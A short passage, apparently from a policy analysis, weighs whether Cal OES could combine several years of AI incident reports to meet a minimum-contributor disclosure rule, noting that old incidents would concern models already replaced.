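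Combining several years of reports would protect developers better. If three developers reported one incident each over three years, Cal OES could publish a total of three without breaking the minimum-contributor rule. But the oldest incident would be about three years old by then, and its developer would probably have replaced the model involved.
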